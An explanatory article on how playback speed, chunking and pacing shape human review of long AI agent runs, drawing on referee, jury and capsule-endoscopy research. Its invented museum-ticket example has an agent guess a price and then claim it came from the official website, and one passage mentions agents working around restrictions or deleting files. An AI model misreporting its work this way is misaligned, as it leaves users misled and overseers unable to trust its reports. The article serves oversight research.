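# Pacing, chunking and replay speed in human review of long AI agent runs

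## What an agent run contains and the ways to show it

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions one after another, such as searching the web, clicking a button, editing a file or running a command. After each action, a language model reads the result and chooses the next action, which the software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out. An *agent run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the request to the final answer. Research papers often call it a trajectory.

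People review agent runs to check an answer before using it or to find where a failed run went wrong. They look at a video, a list of steps, screenshots or a summary, and someone has already decided how fast the video plays, how many steps each list item covers and what to leave out. Pacing, chunking and replay speed are some of these decisions. Few researchers have tested them directly on agent runs. Much of the relevant evidence comes from sports refereeing, medical video reading, code review and the psychology of attention, and it may not carry over.

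### A museum visit in twelve steps

Suppose a user asks a web agent (an agent that operates a browser) what two adults and two children, aged 15 and 4, would pay to visit the Harbour Museum this Saturday. The museum and the run are invented. The agent takes four minutes:

1. It searches the web for the museum's name and the word "tickets".
2. It opens the museum's official website.
3. It closes a cookie notice.
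4. It opens the page on opening hours and scrolls down.
5. It opens the ticket page, where a calendar appears.
6. It clicks Friday instead of Saturday. An adult ticket now costs $24.
7. It selects two adult tickets and leaves a tick box for local residents empty.
8. It looks for a youth price, scrolls to the bottom and finds none.
9. It opens the list of frequent questions and reads that children under five enter free.
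10. It returns to the ticket page and scrolls through it again.
11. It assumes that a 15-year-old pays two thirds of the adult price and adds up: 24 + 24 + 16 + 0 = 64.
12. It sends the answer.

The closing message reads, "Tickets for your family on Saturday cost $64. I took the prices from the museum's official website." Saturday tickets actually cost $28 for an adult and $20 for a 15-year-old, so a family from out of town would owe $76.

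The run contains faults of different kinds. Step 6 is a wrong action, visible for about eight seconds as a highlighted square in a calendar. The guess in step 11 never appears on the museum's pages, so a reviewer can find it only in the agent's reasoning or by asking where the 16 came from. The empty tick box in step 7 is harmless or wrong depending on where the family lives. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a check of a set of test tasks for web agents, uses a definition of error that covers all of these. Its reviewers look for the "first consequential error", the first point at which something the agent did, failed to do or believed without grounds made success clearly less likely, given how many actions it had left. Harmless exploration doesn't count. By that standard, steps 4 and 10 pass and the first consequential error is the click on Friday.

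Real runs have gone wrong in much the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people a browser agent and tasks that included finding how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived out of state. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

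### Log, trace and self-report

A *step* is one cycle in which the agent observes, reasons and acts. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) represents a run as an ordered sequence T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where each step sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ) consists of an observation, reasoning, an action and the web address where the action took place. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead orders each step as thought, action, then observation. This small difference matters when a reviewer judges steps one at a time. In the museum run, the $24 price appears at the end of step 6 if steps begin with a thought, but in *HANSEL*'s notation it may appear at the start of step 7, one step after the click that revealed it.

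A finished run leaves several records, which differ in who wrote them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the plan the agent stated, the log of what it executed and the report it wrote at the end. The scaffold writes the *action log*, recording each action as the agent takes it. The *self-report* is the agent's closing message, here the two sentences about $64. If the museum agent had first said it would select Saturday and read off the prices, its plan and self-report would both name Saturday, and only the log would show Friday. But the log doesn't give the reason for the click or mark the number 16 in the sum as a guess.

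The *trace* is what the interface shows the reviewer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the word for a mixture of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, references and screenshots. A trace therefore usually draws on both the log and text the agent wrote, and one run can have many traces. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) offers four for each run: a live feed that separates reasoning from tool use, a timeline of how the time was spent, a technical log of every call to the model, and the stream of terminal commands.

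The AgentGUI user study gives a first indication that the arrangement of information alone matters. Eight people looked up facts about finished runs in both AgentGUI and an existing dashboard that showed the same categories of information. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. The evidence is limited because the study was small and looking up a fact is easier than judging whether a run is sound.

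### What a designer has to settle

In *live monitoring*, a person watches the run as it happens and can stop it. In *after-the-fact review*, a person judges the record once the run has ended. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports both for its browser tool. It provides a live video stream with controls for taking over from the agent, and later a recording with a scrubber and a list of visited pages. Somebody watching the museum run live could have clicked Saturday, whereas somebody reviewing the recording can't change the run but can return to step 6 as often as they like.

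*Pacing* concerns who or what decides when the next piece appears. Clicking through screenshots is self-paced. Watching a video that plays without stopping is system-paced, and so is watching a live run, which moves at the agent's speed. Most displays mix the two, since almost every video player has a pause button. With *step approval*, the agent pauses at certain points until a person allows the next action, and runs at its own speed in between.

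*Playback speed* is the original duration divided by the viewing duration. At 8x, the museum run lasts 30 seconds, and the highlighted Friday stays on the screen for one second. In slow motion at 0.25x, the run lasts 16 minutes and Friday stays for 32 seconds.

These numbers apply only to screen recordings. A recording has a natural speed because each frame belongs to a moment in the run, but a text log only has an order. Twelve lines about the museum take the same time to read whether the agent needed four minutes or four hours, so a designer who wants to replay a log has to choose a speed. In *RECAP*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a replay viewer for programming sessions with AI assistants. Its timeline can space events in proportion to time or evenly. One student in their data spent 11 minutes cycling through the same error three times. Those minutes fill a long stretch of the time-proportional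 timeline, but with even spacing they take up no more room than a few events that happened within ten seconds. Some logs lack the times needed for proportional spacing. Zhang and colleagues describe one agent framework that records start and end times for each entry, and another that stores only a sequence of roles and contents.

A *chunk* is a group of consecutive steps that the reviewer sees and judges as one unit. The museum run could be shown as twelve chunks, as one, or as four: finding the site (steps 1 to 4), choosing tickets (5 to 7), looking for the youth price (8 to 10), and working out and sending the answer (11 and 12). When a reviewer judges "choosing tickets" as a whole, the wrong day is one of several details in view.

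A designer can also leave out whole steps, such as the cookie notice, or a layer of every step, such as the reasoning. This is a separate decision from speeding up playback. Warp, which makes software for coding agents, edits its agents' screen recordings to remove the stretches in which the agent plans, waits for the network or sits idle, and plays the rest at normal speed. These cuts also remove time the reviewer could use to look at the screen. If the museum agent spent six of the eight seconds after its click on Friday planning its next move, the edited recording would show Friday for two seconds instead of eight, even though the playback speed is nominally 1x.

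The last setting is the order of the steps, which logs show from first to last, while many summaries begin with the answer and work back to the evidence. One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred the original order because an early error shows at once that everything after it is unreliable, and found this hard to check when a summary reversed the steps. But Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, point out that although a linear log suits reading in order, comparing two distant findings means going back and forth and remembering details, and directions the agent abandoned are buried in the middle.

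Displays usually differ in more than one setting. A summary is a very large chunk that leaves out most of the content and often changes the order, so when reviewers do worse with a summary than with a full log, researchers can't tell from that comparison alone which change caused it.

### How much there is to review

Before designing Atlas, a workspace for reading long research runs, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. Participants reported runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and said they typically spent between 30 minutes and more than 2 hours making sense of one. These figures are the participants' own estimates.

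Review time doesn't rise in proportion to run time. One participant had runs of 5 to 30 minutes and needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand them. Another had runs of 5 to more than 19 hours and put the review at "2+" hours. Either long runs contain a lot of waiting or their reviewers read a smaller share of them, and the interviews don't show which. The faults that participants described took up very little text. One participant found by accident that an experiment had a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. Another lost a whole experiment to a single wrong condition in the code, and caught the error only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

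Runs vary just as widely in their number of steps. The 96 web tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed took an average of 12.26 steps over 5.18 pages, about the size of the museum run. The real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a median of 59 actions. A reviewer who spent half a minute on each action would need about half an hour. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an engineering article from November 2026, covers agents that automate tasks lasting days or weeks, and nobody is going to read every step of those runs.

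### Noticing a fault, calling it and being sure

To compare displays, researchers need to count what reviewers get right and wrong, and a single percentage hides too much. Take 50 faulty runs and 50 sound ones, and two reviewers who judge all 100. The counts adapt an example about memory tests from Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*:

| | Faulty, flagged (hits) | Faulty, passed (misses) | Sound, flagged (false alarms) | Sound, passed (correct rejections) |
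|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 |
| Reviewer B | 49 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The *hit rate* is the share of faulty runs that a reviewer flags, 84% for A and 98% for B. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that a reviewer flags, 16% for A and 50% for B. By total correct judgments, A does better, with 84 to B's 74.

Wixted explains why that doesn't follow. Each run raises some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty runs raise more on average, but the groups overlap, since some sound runs look odd and some faulty ones look clean. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups are in the suspicion they raise in a given reviewer. *Response bias* is how readily the reviewer says "faulty", which depends on how much suspicion he or she requires. A and B have practically the same sensitivity. B needs less suspicion to call a run faulty, and so catches nearly every faulty run but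 also wrongly flags half the sound ones. If a missed fault means an irreversible payment, one might well prefer B.

A display can therefore change verdicts without changing what reviewers notice. A reviewer watching at 8x may miss the highlighted Friday, which is a loss of sensitivity. But two reviewers can both see the guessed youth price and disagree about whether it makes the answer unacceptable. Reviewers make such judgments about real agents too. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant saw that the agent had returned five of six matching recipes and called it "probably good enough", and another saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Anything in the display that makes reviewers more lenient or more severe about such problems shifts their verdicts, even when they see the same facts.

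Benk and Miller (2026) produced such a shift in an experiment with 290 people, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Participants judged whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received an AI recommendation, and some received tools for weighing the evidence without a recommendation. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those who worked alone. People who had only the tools did not differ reliably from those who worked alone. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, though a real difference may have gone undetected. Judging sets of words is very different from reviewing browser logs, so the experiment makes the effect plausible for agent review but doesn't show how large it would be.

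Reviewers' confidence can also change while their verdicts stay the same. Wixted describes a six-point scale, which for agent runs would go from "definitely sound" to "definitely faulty". The scale has five boundaries between its points, and only the middle one decides the verdict. If a display moves the outermost boundaries towards the middle, reviewers say "definitely" more often, but the counts in the table don't change.

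In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people each judged four finished runs in a plain trace and four in a new display with highlighted evidence and a checklist of requirements. With the new display, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two verdicts in 48, and mean confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. For wrong answers that participants accepted, confidence rose more, from 3.64 to 4.82. Researchers call it *overreliance* when people accept a wrong result because the system or its explanation looks sound. The study is too small to estimate the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the rise in confidence across all answers easily includes zero, and the one for wrongly accepted answers only just excludes it.

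## Slow motion and judgements of intent

Reviewers slow a recording down to see more detail, but slow motion can also change how they interpret it, particularly whether an act looks deliberate. For many agent runs, intent doesn't matter. The museum agent's $64 is wrong whatever led to the click on Friday. But when an agent has deleted a file or worked around a restriction, somebody may have to decide whether that was a slip or part of a plan, and how seriously to take it. The evidence on slow motion comes from films of people, mostly people hurting one another.

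### A shooting at two speeds

In 2009 a Pennsylvania jury considered the case of John Lewis, who had pleaded guilty to murder for shooting a police officer during a doughnut shop robbery. The jury had to decide whether he had panicked or had killed with premeditation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?* Jurors saw repeated slow-motion replays of the shooting, and Lewis's attorney argued on appeal that these had made a reflex look intentional. The appellate court rejected the argument, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016).

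*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the actions more intentional than people who watched at regular speed. One football clip showed a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle. In Chicago Booth's press release, *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, Burns says slow-motion viewers thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet, had more of a plan, and had more opportunity to avoid the hit.

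The researchers then used the answers about the murder video to simulate juries of 12 people. Before any discussion, 39 of 1,000 juries of regular-speed viewers were unanimous for conviction, compared with 150 of 1,000 juries of slow-motion viewers. The effect on a single viewer is much smaller than this fourfold difference, which is so large because all twelve jurors have to agree. If jurors decide independently, the results correspond to about 76% of individual regular-speed viewers and 85% of slow-motion viewers favouring conviction. Most agent runs have one reviewer, so this gap of nine percentage points is the better guide.

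Caruso and colleagues trace the effect partly to an impression that the person on film had more time to act. Viewers at regular speed rated the gunman's time to assess the situation at 55 on a scale from 0 (almost no time) to 100 (quite a lot), while slow-motion viewers rated it at 69, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*. The effect was weaker when participants learned how many seconds had really passed, but slow-motion viewers still felt that the gunman had had longer and still saw more intent.

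In four further experiments with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues showed viewers the events at both speeds. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, so rewatching a slow replay at normal speed is only a partial remedy.

### Why a speed label is not enough

One possible explanation for the impression of intent is that viewers misjudge the playback speed and so miscalculate how long the action originally took. *Time and video speed perception* sets out this calculation. A four-second throw played at 0.25x lasts 16 seconds on screen. A viewer who takes the speed for 0.375x will conclude that the throw took six seconds, and may think the player had 50% more time than he did. Sperl and colleagues found in 2021 that such errors disappeared once viewers knew how much the video had been slowed. If these errors also caused the impression of intent, a label showing the playback speed should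 correct both.

Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, showed participants four clips of fouls from a college basketball match, each at original, half and quarter speed. Participants rated how intentional each foul was from 0 to 10. One group also saw the speed stamped in the corner of the video. In the full sample of 102 people, this group gave lower ratings overall, but its ratings rose with slow motion about as much as the other group's did, so the stamp did not remove the effect. The study may have been too small to detect a modest reduction in the effect.

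Compared with original speed, quarter speed raised the intent ratings by a standardized difference of 0.28, conventionally considered a small effect, while half speed made no reliable difference. People who felt that the player had plenty of time also tended to rate the foul as more intentional (a correlation of 0.57), but their estimates of the duration in seconds showed no such link. This fits the proposal by Caruso and colleagues that a feeling of available time matters more than a number of seconds. However, participants answered the questions about intent and available time together, so they may simply have given matching answers.

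Another possible cause is adaptation. Slowed movement begins to look normal after some exposure, and a viewer may then treat the extra time as time the person really had. A post on a University of Lincoln research blog about Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) reports that adaptation set in after 30 seconds of slow motion, with further five-second clips shown during testing. The post advises courts to keep slow viewing as short as possible and to avoid repeating it. A reviewer who watches ten minutes of slowed footage could be more affected than one who slows down a single moment, although none of the studies of intent tested this.

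### Harsher cards from the same referees

Referees have much more practice than jurors in judging violence on video, and they have written rules for what they see. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) recruited 88 elite referees from five European countries for *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*. Each referee judged 60 tackles from international association football matches, half in real time and half at quarter speed. The clips showed the same action at both speeds, so they lasted about 3 seconds in real time and 12 in slow motion. After a single viewing, the referee had ten seconds to decide whether the tackle was a foul and whether it deserved no card, a yellow card (a caution) or a red card (sending the player off).

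Two former international referees had agreed on a reference decision for each tackle. The participants' choice of card matched it in 63% of cases in slow motion and 61% in real time, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in the researchers' statistical model, slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe sanction by about 2.5.

The coefficients of that model show how both results can be true. For an average referee and an average tackle, they imply these rounded shares of decisions:

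| Reference decision | Playback | No card | Yellow card | Red card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | Real time | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| No card | Slow motion | 28% | 69% | 2% |
| Yellow card | Real time | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Yellow card | Slow motion | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Red card | Real time | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| Red card | Slow motion | 1% | 37% | 63% |

For tackles that deserved a yellow card, agreement stays at 81% in slow motion, but half as many referees are too lenient and twice as many are too severe. This shift toward severity improves agreement for red-card tackles and worsens it for tackles that deserved no card. Because these gains and losses largely cancel out, slow motion changes the referees' response bias much more than their sensitivity.

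"Too severe" here means more severe than the decisions of the two former referees. There is no objective measure of how reckless a tackle was, and the two had watched the clips at both speeds, so their decisions may contain some of the same bias. Hüttner and colleagues point out that intent might just as well be underestimated at normal speed as overestimated in slow motion. The experiment shows that playback speed affects the verdict, but it can't show which speed gives the fairer one.

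Slow motion does help with questions that have a firmer answer. In a 2017 study using re-enacted scenes, Spitz and colleagues found that referees were better at telling fouls from fair play in slow motion, especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing at once. Slow motion did not make their choice of card more accurate.

### The English officials

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, doubted that the bias was general. They objected that the sports experiment by Caruso and colleagues used only one clip and participants recruited online, and that Spitz and colleagues had asked about cards but not intent. Mather and Breivik tested 80 of the 100 officials who referee or assist in England's top two divisions, using 60 incidents from leagues abroad. The on-field referees had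 ruled 20 of these ordinary fouls, 20 yellow-card offences and 20 red-card offences.

Before each decision, an official watched two clips of the incident, either both in real time, both at quarter speed, or one of each. The official then rated how heavy the contact was, said whether it was deliberate and chose a sanction. Officials called the contact deliberate in 53.8% of judgments after two slow clips and 56.3% after two real-time clips. The difference was not significant, and its direction was opposite to the one predicted.

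The effect of replay speed depended on the incident. In slow motion, yellow-card offences looked milder and red-card offences looked worse. Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion may help officials separate moderate from severe offences, but two of their results make this less convincing. Ordinary fouls tended to look worse in slow motion, which brought them closer to the yellow-card offences. The officials also matched the sanctions later agreed by a panel of senior referees in 55.4% of cases after slow motion and 55.0% after real time. If slow motion had made offences easier to tell apart, one would expect more agreement with the panel.

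Mather and Breivik also compared officials who saw the slow clip first with officials who saw it second. The order made no significant difference to judgments of intent or to sanctions, but contact seemed heavier to officials who saw the slow clip first.

Both studies tested elite referees, so expertise can't fully explain why their results differed. The difference in their clips is a better explanation. Spitz and colleagues showed the same stretch of play at both speeds, so their slow-motion viewers had four times as long to look. Mather and Breivik made every clip last six seconds. Their real-time clips showed six seconds of play, including some of the build-up, while the slow ones showed only a second and a half around the moment of contact. If a longer look makes a tackle seem more planned, equal viewing times would remove part of the slow-motion effect. The build-up could also have revealed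 what a player was trying to do, and only the real-time viewers saw most of it.

The questions also differed between studies. An official who becomes slightly more suspicious may still answer "not deliberate" when the only alternative is "deliberate", whereas a rating from 0 to 10 can register the change. The basketball study used such a scale, and its slow clips also gave viewers more time to look. None of these experiments changed speed while holding both the visible action and the viewing time constant. That is impossible because slowing down an action makes it last longer, but researchers can compensate by giving real-time viewers extra replays or a longer pause.

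The evidence for a slow-motion bias is therefore fairly good for untrained viewers judging a harmful act, but the question is unsettled for experts. In both referee studies, slow motion did not reliably bring card decisions closer to a panel's.

### The rule for video referees

The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes the laws of football, including those for video assistant referees, who check recordings during a match. Under IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, these officials should generally use slow motion only for facts, such as a player's position, the point of contact in a physical offence or handball, and whether the ball was out of play. They should use normal speed to judge the "intensity" of an offence. The 2019/20 edition, which Mather and Breivik quote, also prescribed normal speed for deciding whether a handball was an offence.

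Converse, who co-authored the 2016 experiments, makes a similar distinction in the University of Virginia's *Study video evidence may be misleading*. He considers slow replays useful for working out what happened but problematic for inferring what someone was thinking.

A single handball incident may need to be reviewed at both speeds. The refereeing newsletter refsplaining, in *What training do video assistant referees receive?*, notes that a player can look guilty on a freeze frame even though the movement was reasonable. But a goal doesn't count if the ball touches the scorer's arm immediately before it. The referee then needs to know only whether and where the ball touched the arm, and several freeze frames from different angles may be ideal for that.

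Mather and Breivik argue that IFAB could relax the restriction, and their results do weaken the claim that slow motion always makes offences look worse. But the restriction seems to do little harm, since neither referee study found a reliable gain in agreement on cards from slow motion. The choice of speed may also affect more decisions now. FIFA's *The IFAB introduces further measures to improve match flow and player behaviour* (2026) reports that IFAB added second yellow cards to video review in February 2026. A second yellow card sends a player off, and Spitz and colleagues' model implies that slow motion pushes borderline tackles from no card to yellow.

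### Robots, pedestrians and a purple blob

These viewers were all judging people, whose ability to act intentionally was not in doubt. With a machine, playback speed might also affect whether viewers see any intention at all. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) proposed that people most readily see a mind in things that move at about human speed, a tendency they call *timescale bias*.

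In their first study, 240 survey respondents rated how fast various animals, plants and a rock move and how much each appears to have a mind. Among the animals, respondents gave the highest mind ratings to those they thought moved at close to human speed, and brain weight did not explain the pattern. But people hold many other beliefs about familiar animals, so the second study used films of unfamiliar objects.

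Sixty-three students watched nine films, which showed action figures, an animation of two shapes, or robots running, jumping, hammering a nail or navigating a room or rough ground. Each student saw three films at roughly human tempo, three slowed to between 0.07 and 0.45 times that speed, and three accelerated to between 2.5 and 8 times. After each film, the student rated the consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence of the figures, shapes or robot. With the four ratings combined, those moving at human tempo scored highest and the accelerated ones lowest. The researchers suggest that fast movement may have lowered the ratings by making the targets look automated.

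The slow films lasted 88 seconds on average and the fast ones lasted three seconds, so viewing time could have contributed here as well. In another experiment, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. Only the speed of the people in the background varied between versions. Students attributed more mind to the blob when its speed matched that of the people around it. The effect was modest, but differences in viewing time or in the visibility of the blob's actions can't explain it.

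It is less clear what these ratings measure. In a further study, the researchers filmed people walking down a street at different speeds, and those who walked at an average pace seemed more intelligent and competent. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) suggest that viewers may simply have a more favourable impression of people who move at average speed. Preston also co-wrote the original study. Having a favourable impression of a pedestrian is very different from suspecting that somebody broke a rule on purpose.

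Speed is only one of the cues viewers use to judge intent. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) compared random movement, movement towards a goal, and movement that suggests one figure is responding to another's thoughts. How much intention people saw depended on how the type of movement combined with human features and with the figure's label. Calling a program an "assistant" or giving it a face might therefore change how much intent viewers see in a replay, whatever its speed.

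Slowing down a film of a person makes a harmful act look more intentional (the slow-motion effect), but slowing down a robot that already moves at human tempo makes it look less like something with intentions (timescale bias). The studies differ too much to contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that slow motion will make a machine's actions look more deliberate.

### A two-second click

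None of these experiments used a software agent, so applying their results to agent runs is an inference. The studies with robot films come closest, but they measured a general impression of mind, not whether viewers thought a particular fault was deliberate.

Suppose the museum agent clicked Friday instead of Saturday two seconds after the calendar appeared. A reviewer stepping through the recording frame by frame might spend a minute on those two seconds. Saturday is visible beside Friday in every frame, and after a minute of looking at both, it becomes hard to imagine how anyone could confuse them. According to Caruso and colleagues' explanation, the reviewer treats that minute as time the agent had to think, so an ordinary mistake starts to look like a decision.

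This effect is probably weaker with an agent than with a gunman or a footballer. A browser agent's click may involve no visible movement, so slow motion has little to stretch. Reviewers often look at separate screenshots, which are more like the referee's freeze frames than slowed film. Choosing the wrong day is also not a violent act. A closer parallel would be an agent that deletes the only copy of a file after a confirmation box has been open for two seconds.

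A more basic difference is that the two seconds limit how much planning a person could have done, which is why the feeling of extra time is misleading. In two seconds, a language model can produce several sentences of reasoning, or none if the software was waiting for the page to load. Normal speed is therefore not a natural standard for judging an agent's intent. A reviewer may be just as wrong to take the click for a reflex at 1x as to take it for a plan after studying it frame by frame.

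Only half of IFAB's rule applies to agent runs. Slow playback and still frames suit factual questions, such as which day the agent selected or whether a warning was on the screen before it clicked. For judging intent, replaying the video at normal speed is a poor substitute for reading the reasoning recorded before the action and checking what information the agent had received. If the museum agent had written that Friday was cheaper and would make a better answer, that would be evidence of a deliberate choice. If its reasoning still referred to Saturday after the click, a slip would be more likely. Recorded reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but it is far more direct evidence of intent than the length of a clip.

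The agent's own speed makes it harder to predict how replay speed will affect judgements of intent. The museum run averages 20 seconds per step. If that looks slow beside a person using the same website, timescale bias implies that moderately speeding up the replay would make the agent seem more purposeful, whereas the slow-motion studies imply that slowing it down would. If an agent fills in a form faster than anyone could type, both lines of research imply that slowing the replay to human speed should make the agent look more deliberate.

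Slow motion's effect on judgements of severity may matter more often than its effect on judgements of intent, because many reviewers have to grade how serious a fault is and few have to decide whether the agent meant it. If Spitz and colleagues are right, two reviewers can agree that the agent clicked Friday and still grade the fault differently because one of them watched it in slow motion. A team can guard against this with little effort by having reviewers write down what happened before they grade it, and by recording the playback speed they used.

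## Fast playback and what it hides

Fast playback shortens a review by reducing exposure time, which is how long each event stays on the screen. At 8x, a 90-minute screen recording of an agent run lasts 11 minutes and 15 seconds, and a dialog box that was open for four seconds stays on the screen for half a second. If the event's original duration is known, exposure time is that duration divided by the playback speed. It can also be calculated from the frame count, since an event that fills k frames of a recording played at r frames a second stays on the screen for k/r seconds. Three frames last 0.3 seconds at 10 frames a second and 0.15 seconds at 20.

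Half a second is probably long enough for a reviewer to notice that a box has appeared, but not to read it. Adults read roughly 250 words a minute, or about four a second, so the reviewer would read about two words. A twelve-word warning takes about three seconds to read, so the reviewer could finish it only at playback speeds up to about 1.4x.

Very fast playback can also skip an event entirely. At 32x, a player that shows 30 frames a second shows frames that are about a second apart in the original recording. A message that was open for half a second has a slightly less than even chance of appearing at all.

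Noticing something (detection) and understanding it (comprehension) therefore need different amounts of time. Researchers have mostly studied them separately. Most of the evidence on detection comes from medical and surveillance video, and most of the evidence on comprehension comes from lectures and reading.

### A camera in a pill

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. *Training in Capsule Endoscopy* (Sidhu, McAlindon and colleagues, 2012) reports that the recording lasts about 8 to 11 hours. A clinician reads it in 30 to 120 minutes, using software that can show 5 to 40 images a second. The task resembles looking for a fault in a long agent run because most of the recording is uneventful, a lesion may appear in only a few frames, and the reader doesn't know whether there is one. Many capsules take two pictures a second, so reading at 10 images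 a second is 5x playback.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy limits playback to 10 images a second when the software shows one image at a time (single view) and 20 when it shows two or more side by side (Rondonotti, Spada and colleagues, 2018, *Small-bowel capsule endoscopy and device-assisted enteroscopy for diagnosis and treatment*). It advises going slower in the first part of the small bowel, where the capsule moves quickly round sharp bends and bile and foam can cover the wall. A lesion there may fill fewer frames, and when k is smaller, r must be smaller too. The society's later standards, *Performance measures for small-bowel endoscopy* (Sidhu, Carretero and colleagues, 2025), keep both limits and add an audit to check that at least 90% of a clinic's recordings, and preferably 95%, comply.

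The evidence for these precise numbers is rather thin. In 2018 the society made the limits a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence, although the evidence was rated moderate in the 2025 standards. Rondonotti and colleagues write that there is no evidence-based optimum. Some studies found few missed lesions at any speed, while others found more misses at higher speeds. Most studies also used 10 images a second in single view as their reference, so they can't show what a reader would gain by slowing to five.

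The higher limit for multiple views looks odd until one works out the exposure times. The rate counts all the images shown, so a screen with four images at 20 a second changes only five times a second. If the software shows v images side by side, each stays for v/r seconds, and some part of a lesion that fills k consecutive images stays in view for (k + v − 1)/r seconds on average. For a lesion that fills three images, this gives:

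| View | Images per second | Each image stays | The lesion stays, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 10 | 0.10 s | 0.30 s |
| Single | 15 | 0.07 s | 0.20 s |
| Single | 25 | 0.04 s | 0.12 s |
| Double | 20 | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |
| Quadruple | 20 | 0.20 s | 0.30 s |
| Quadruple | 30 | 0.13 s | 0.20 s |

Quadruple view at 20 images a second takes half as long as single view at 10 and keeps this lesion on screen for the same time, but the reader has to watch four smaller images at once.

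### How much readers miss

A team that included the gastroenterologist Eric Goldberg asked 17 clinicians to read 24 short clips, 18 of which showed lesions, in single view at 15 and 25 images a second and in quadruple view at 20 and 30. Health24 (2012) reported that clinicians detected only 26% of the abnormalities in single view at 25 images a second, compared with between 43% and 47% in the other three settings. Quadruple view at 30 has a higher nominal speed than single view at 25, but by the calculation above it keeps a three-image lesion in view for 0.20 seconds instead of 0.12. Exposure time, not the number of images per second, predicts the result here.

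Goldberg concluded that "we need to be reading much more slowly". The drop to 26% supports him. But in the other three settings clinicians still missed more than half of the abnormalities, and an exposure of 0.30 seconds was not clearly better than 0.20. Some lesions are hard to recognize however long they stay on screen, so a slower speed limit won't help much with those.

In *PTU-229 The effect of frame rate and view mode on lesion detectability*, Nakamura, Murino and colleagues (2012) varied speed and view separately. Three expert and three non-expert readers each watched the same short clip under nine combinations of speed and view, in random order. The clip contained 60 images of angioectasias, which are small abnormal blood vessels. Readers pressed a counter for every image that showed one and could not stop the clip.

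| Images per second | Reading time | Positive images counted, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 s | 45 |
| 15 | 34 s | 31 |
| 25 | 20 s | 22 |

Going from 10 to 25 images a second cut viewing time by 63%, but readers counted only about half as many images. They did best with quadruple view at 10 images a second, counting 51 of 60, and worst with single view at 25, counting 14. Experts averaged 32 and non-experts 34, which was not a significant difference.

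The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of speed on what readers see. At 25 images a second, consecutive positive images appear a twenty-fifth of a second apart, and nobody can press a counter that fast. Readers may have seen some of the images they didn't count. But the task was also too easy in one respect, because readers knew which kind of lesion to look for. The counts also leave out false alarms, so they can't separate a loss of sensitivity from a change in how readily readers pressed.

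A missed image is also not the same as a missed lesion, since one sighting is enough. Suppose that a reader has the same chance p of catching each image, independently of the others. The chance of catching a lesion that fills k images is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. The counts above give p = 0.75 at 10 images a second and about 0.37 at 25:

| Images showing the lesion | Caught at 10 images a second | Caught at 25 images a second |
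|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% |

These percentages are too optimistic because they treat images as independent, when a lesion that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next. But the pattern helps explain why studies of reading speed disagree. Speed will matter a great deal in studies where lesions appear only briefly, but hardly at all where they span many frames.

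It also fits practical experience with faster reading. Two investigators read the recordings of 70 patients in single view at 10 images a second, which took 22 minutes on average, and in quadruple view at 20, which took 12. With the faster method they found only slightly fewer small lesions and recognized widespread inflammation equally well, but they missed one suspected lymphoma. A single miss like that barely changes the average detection rate, even though it may be the only finding that matters for the patient.

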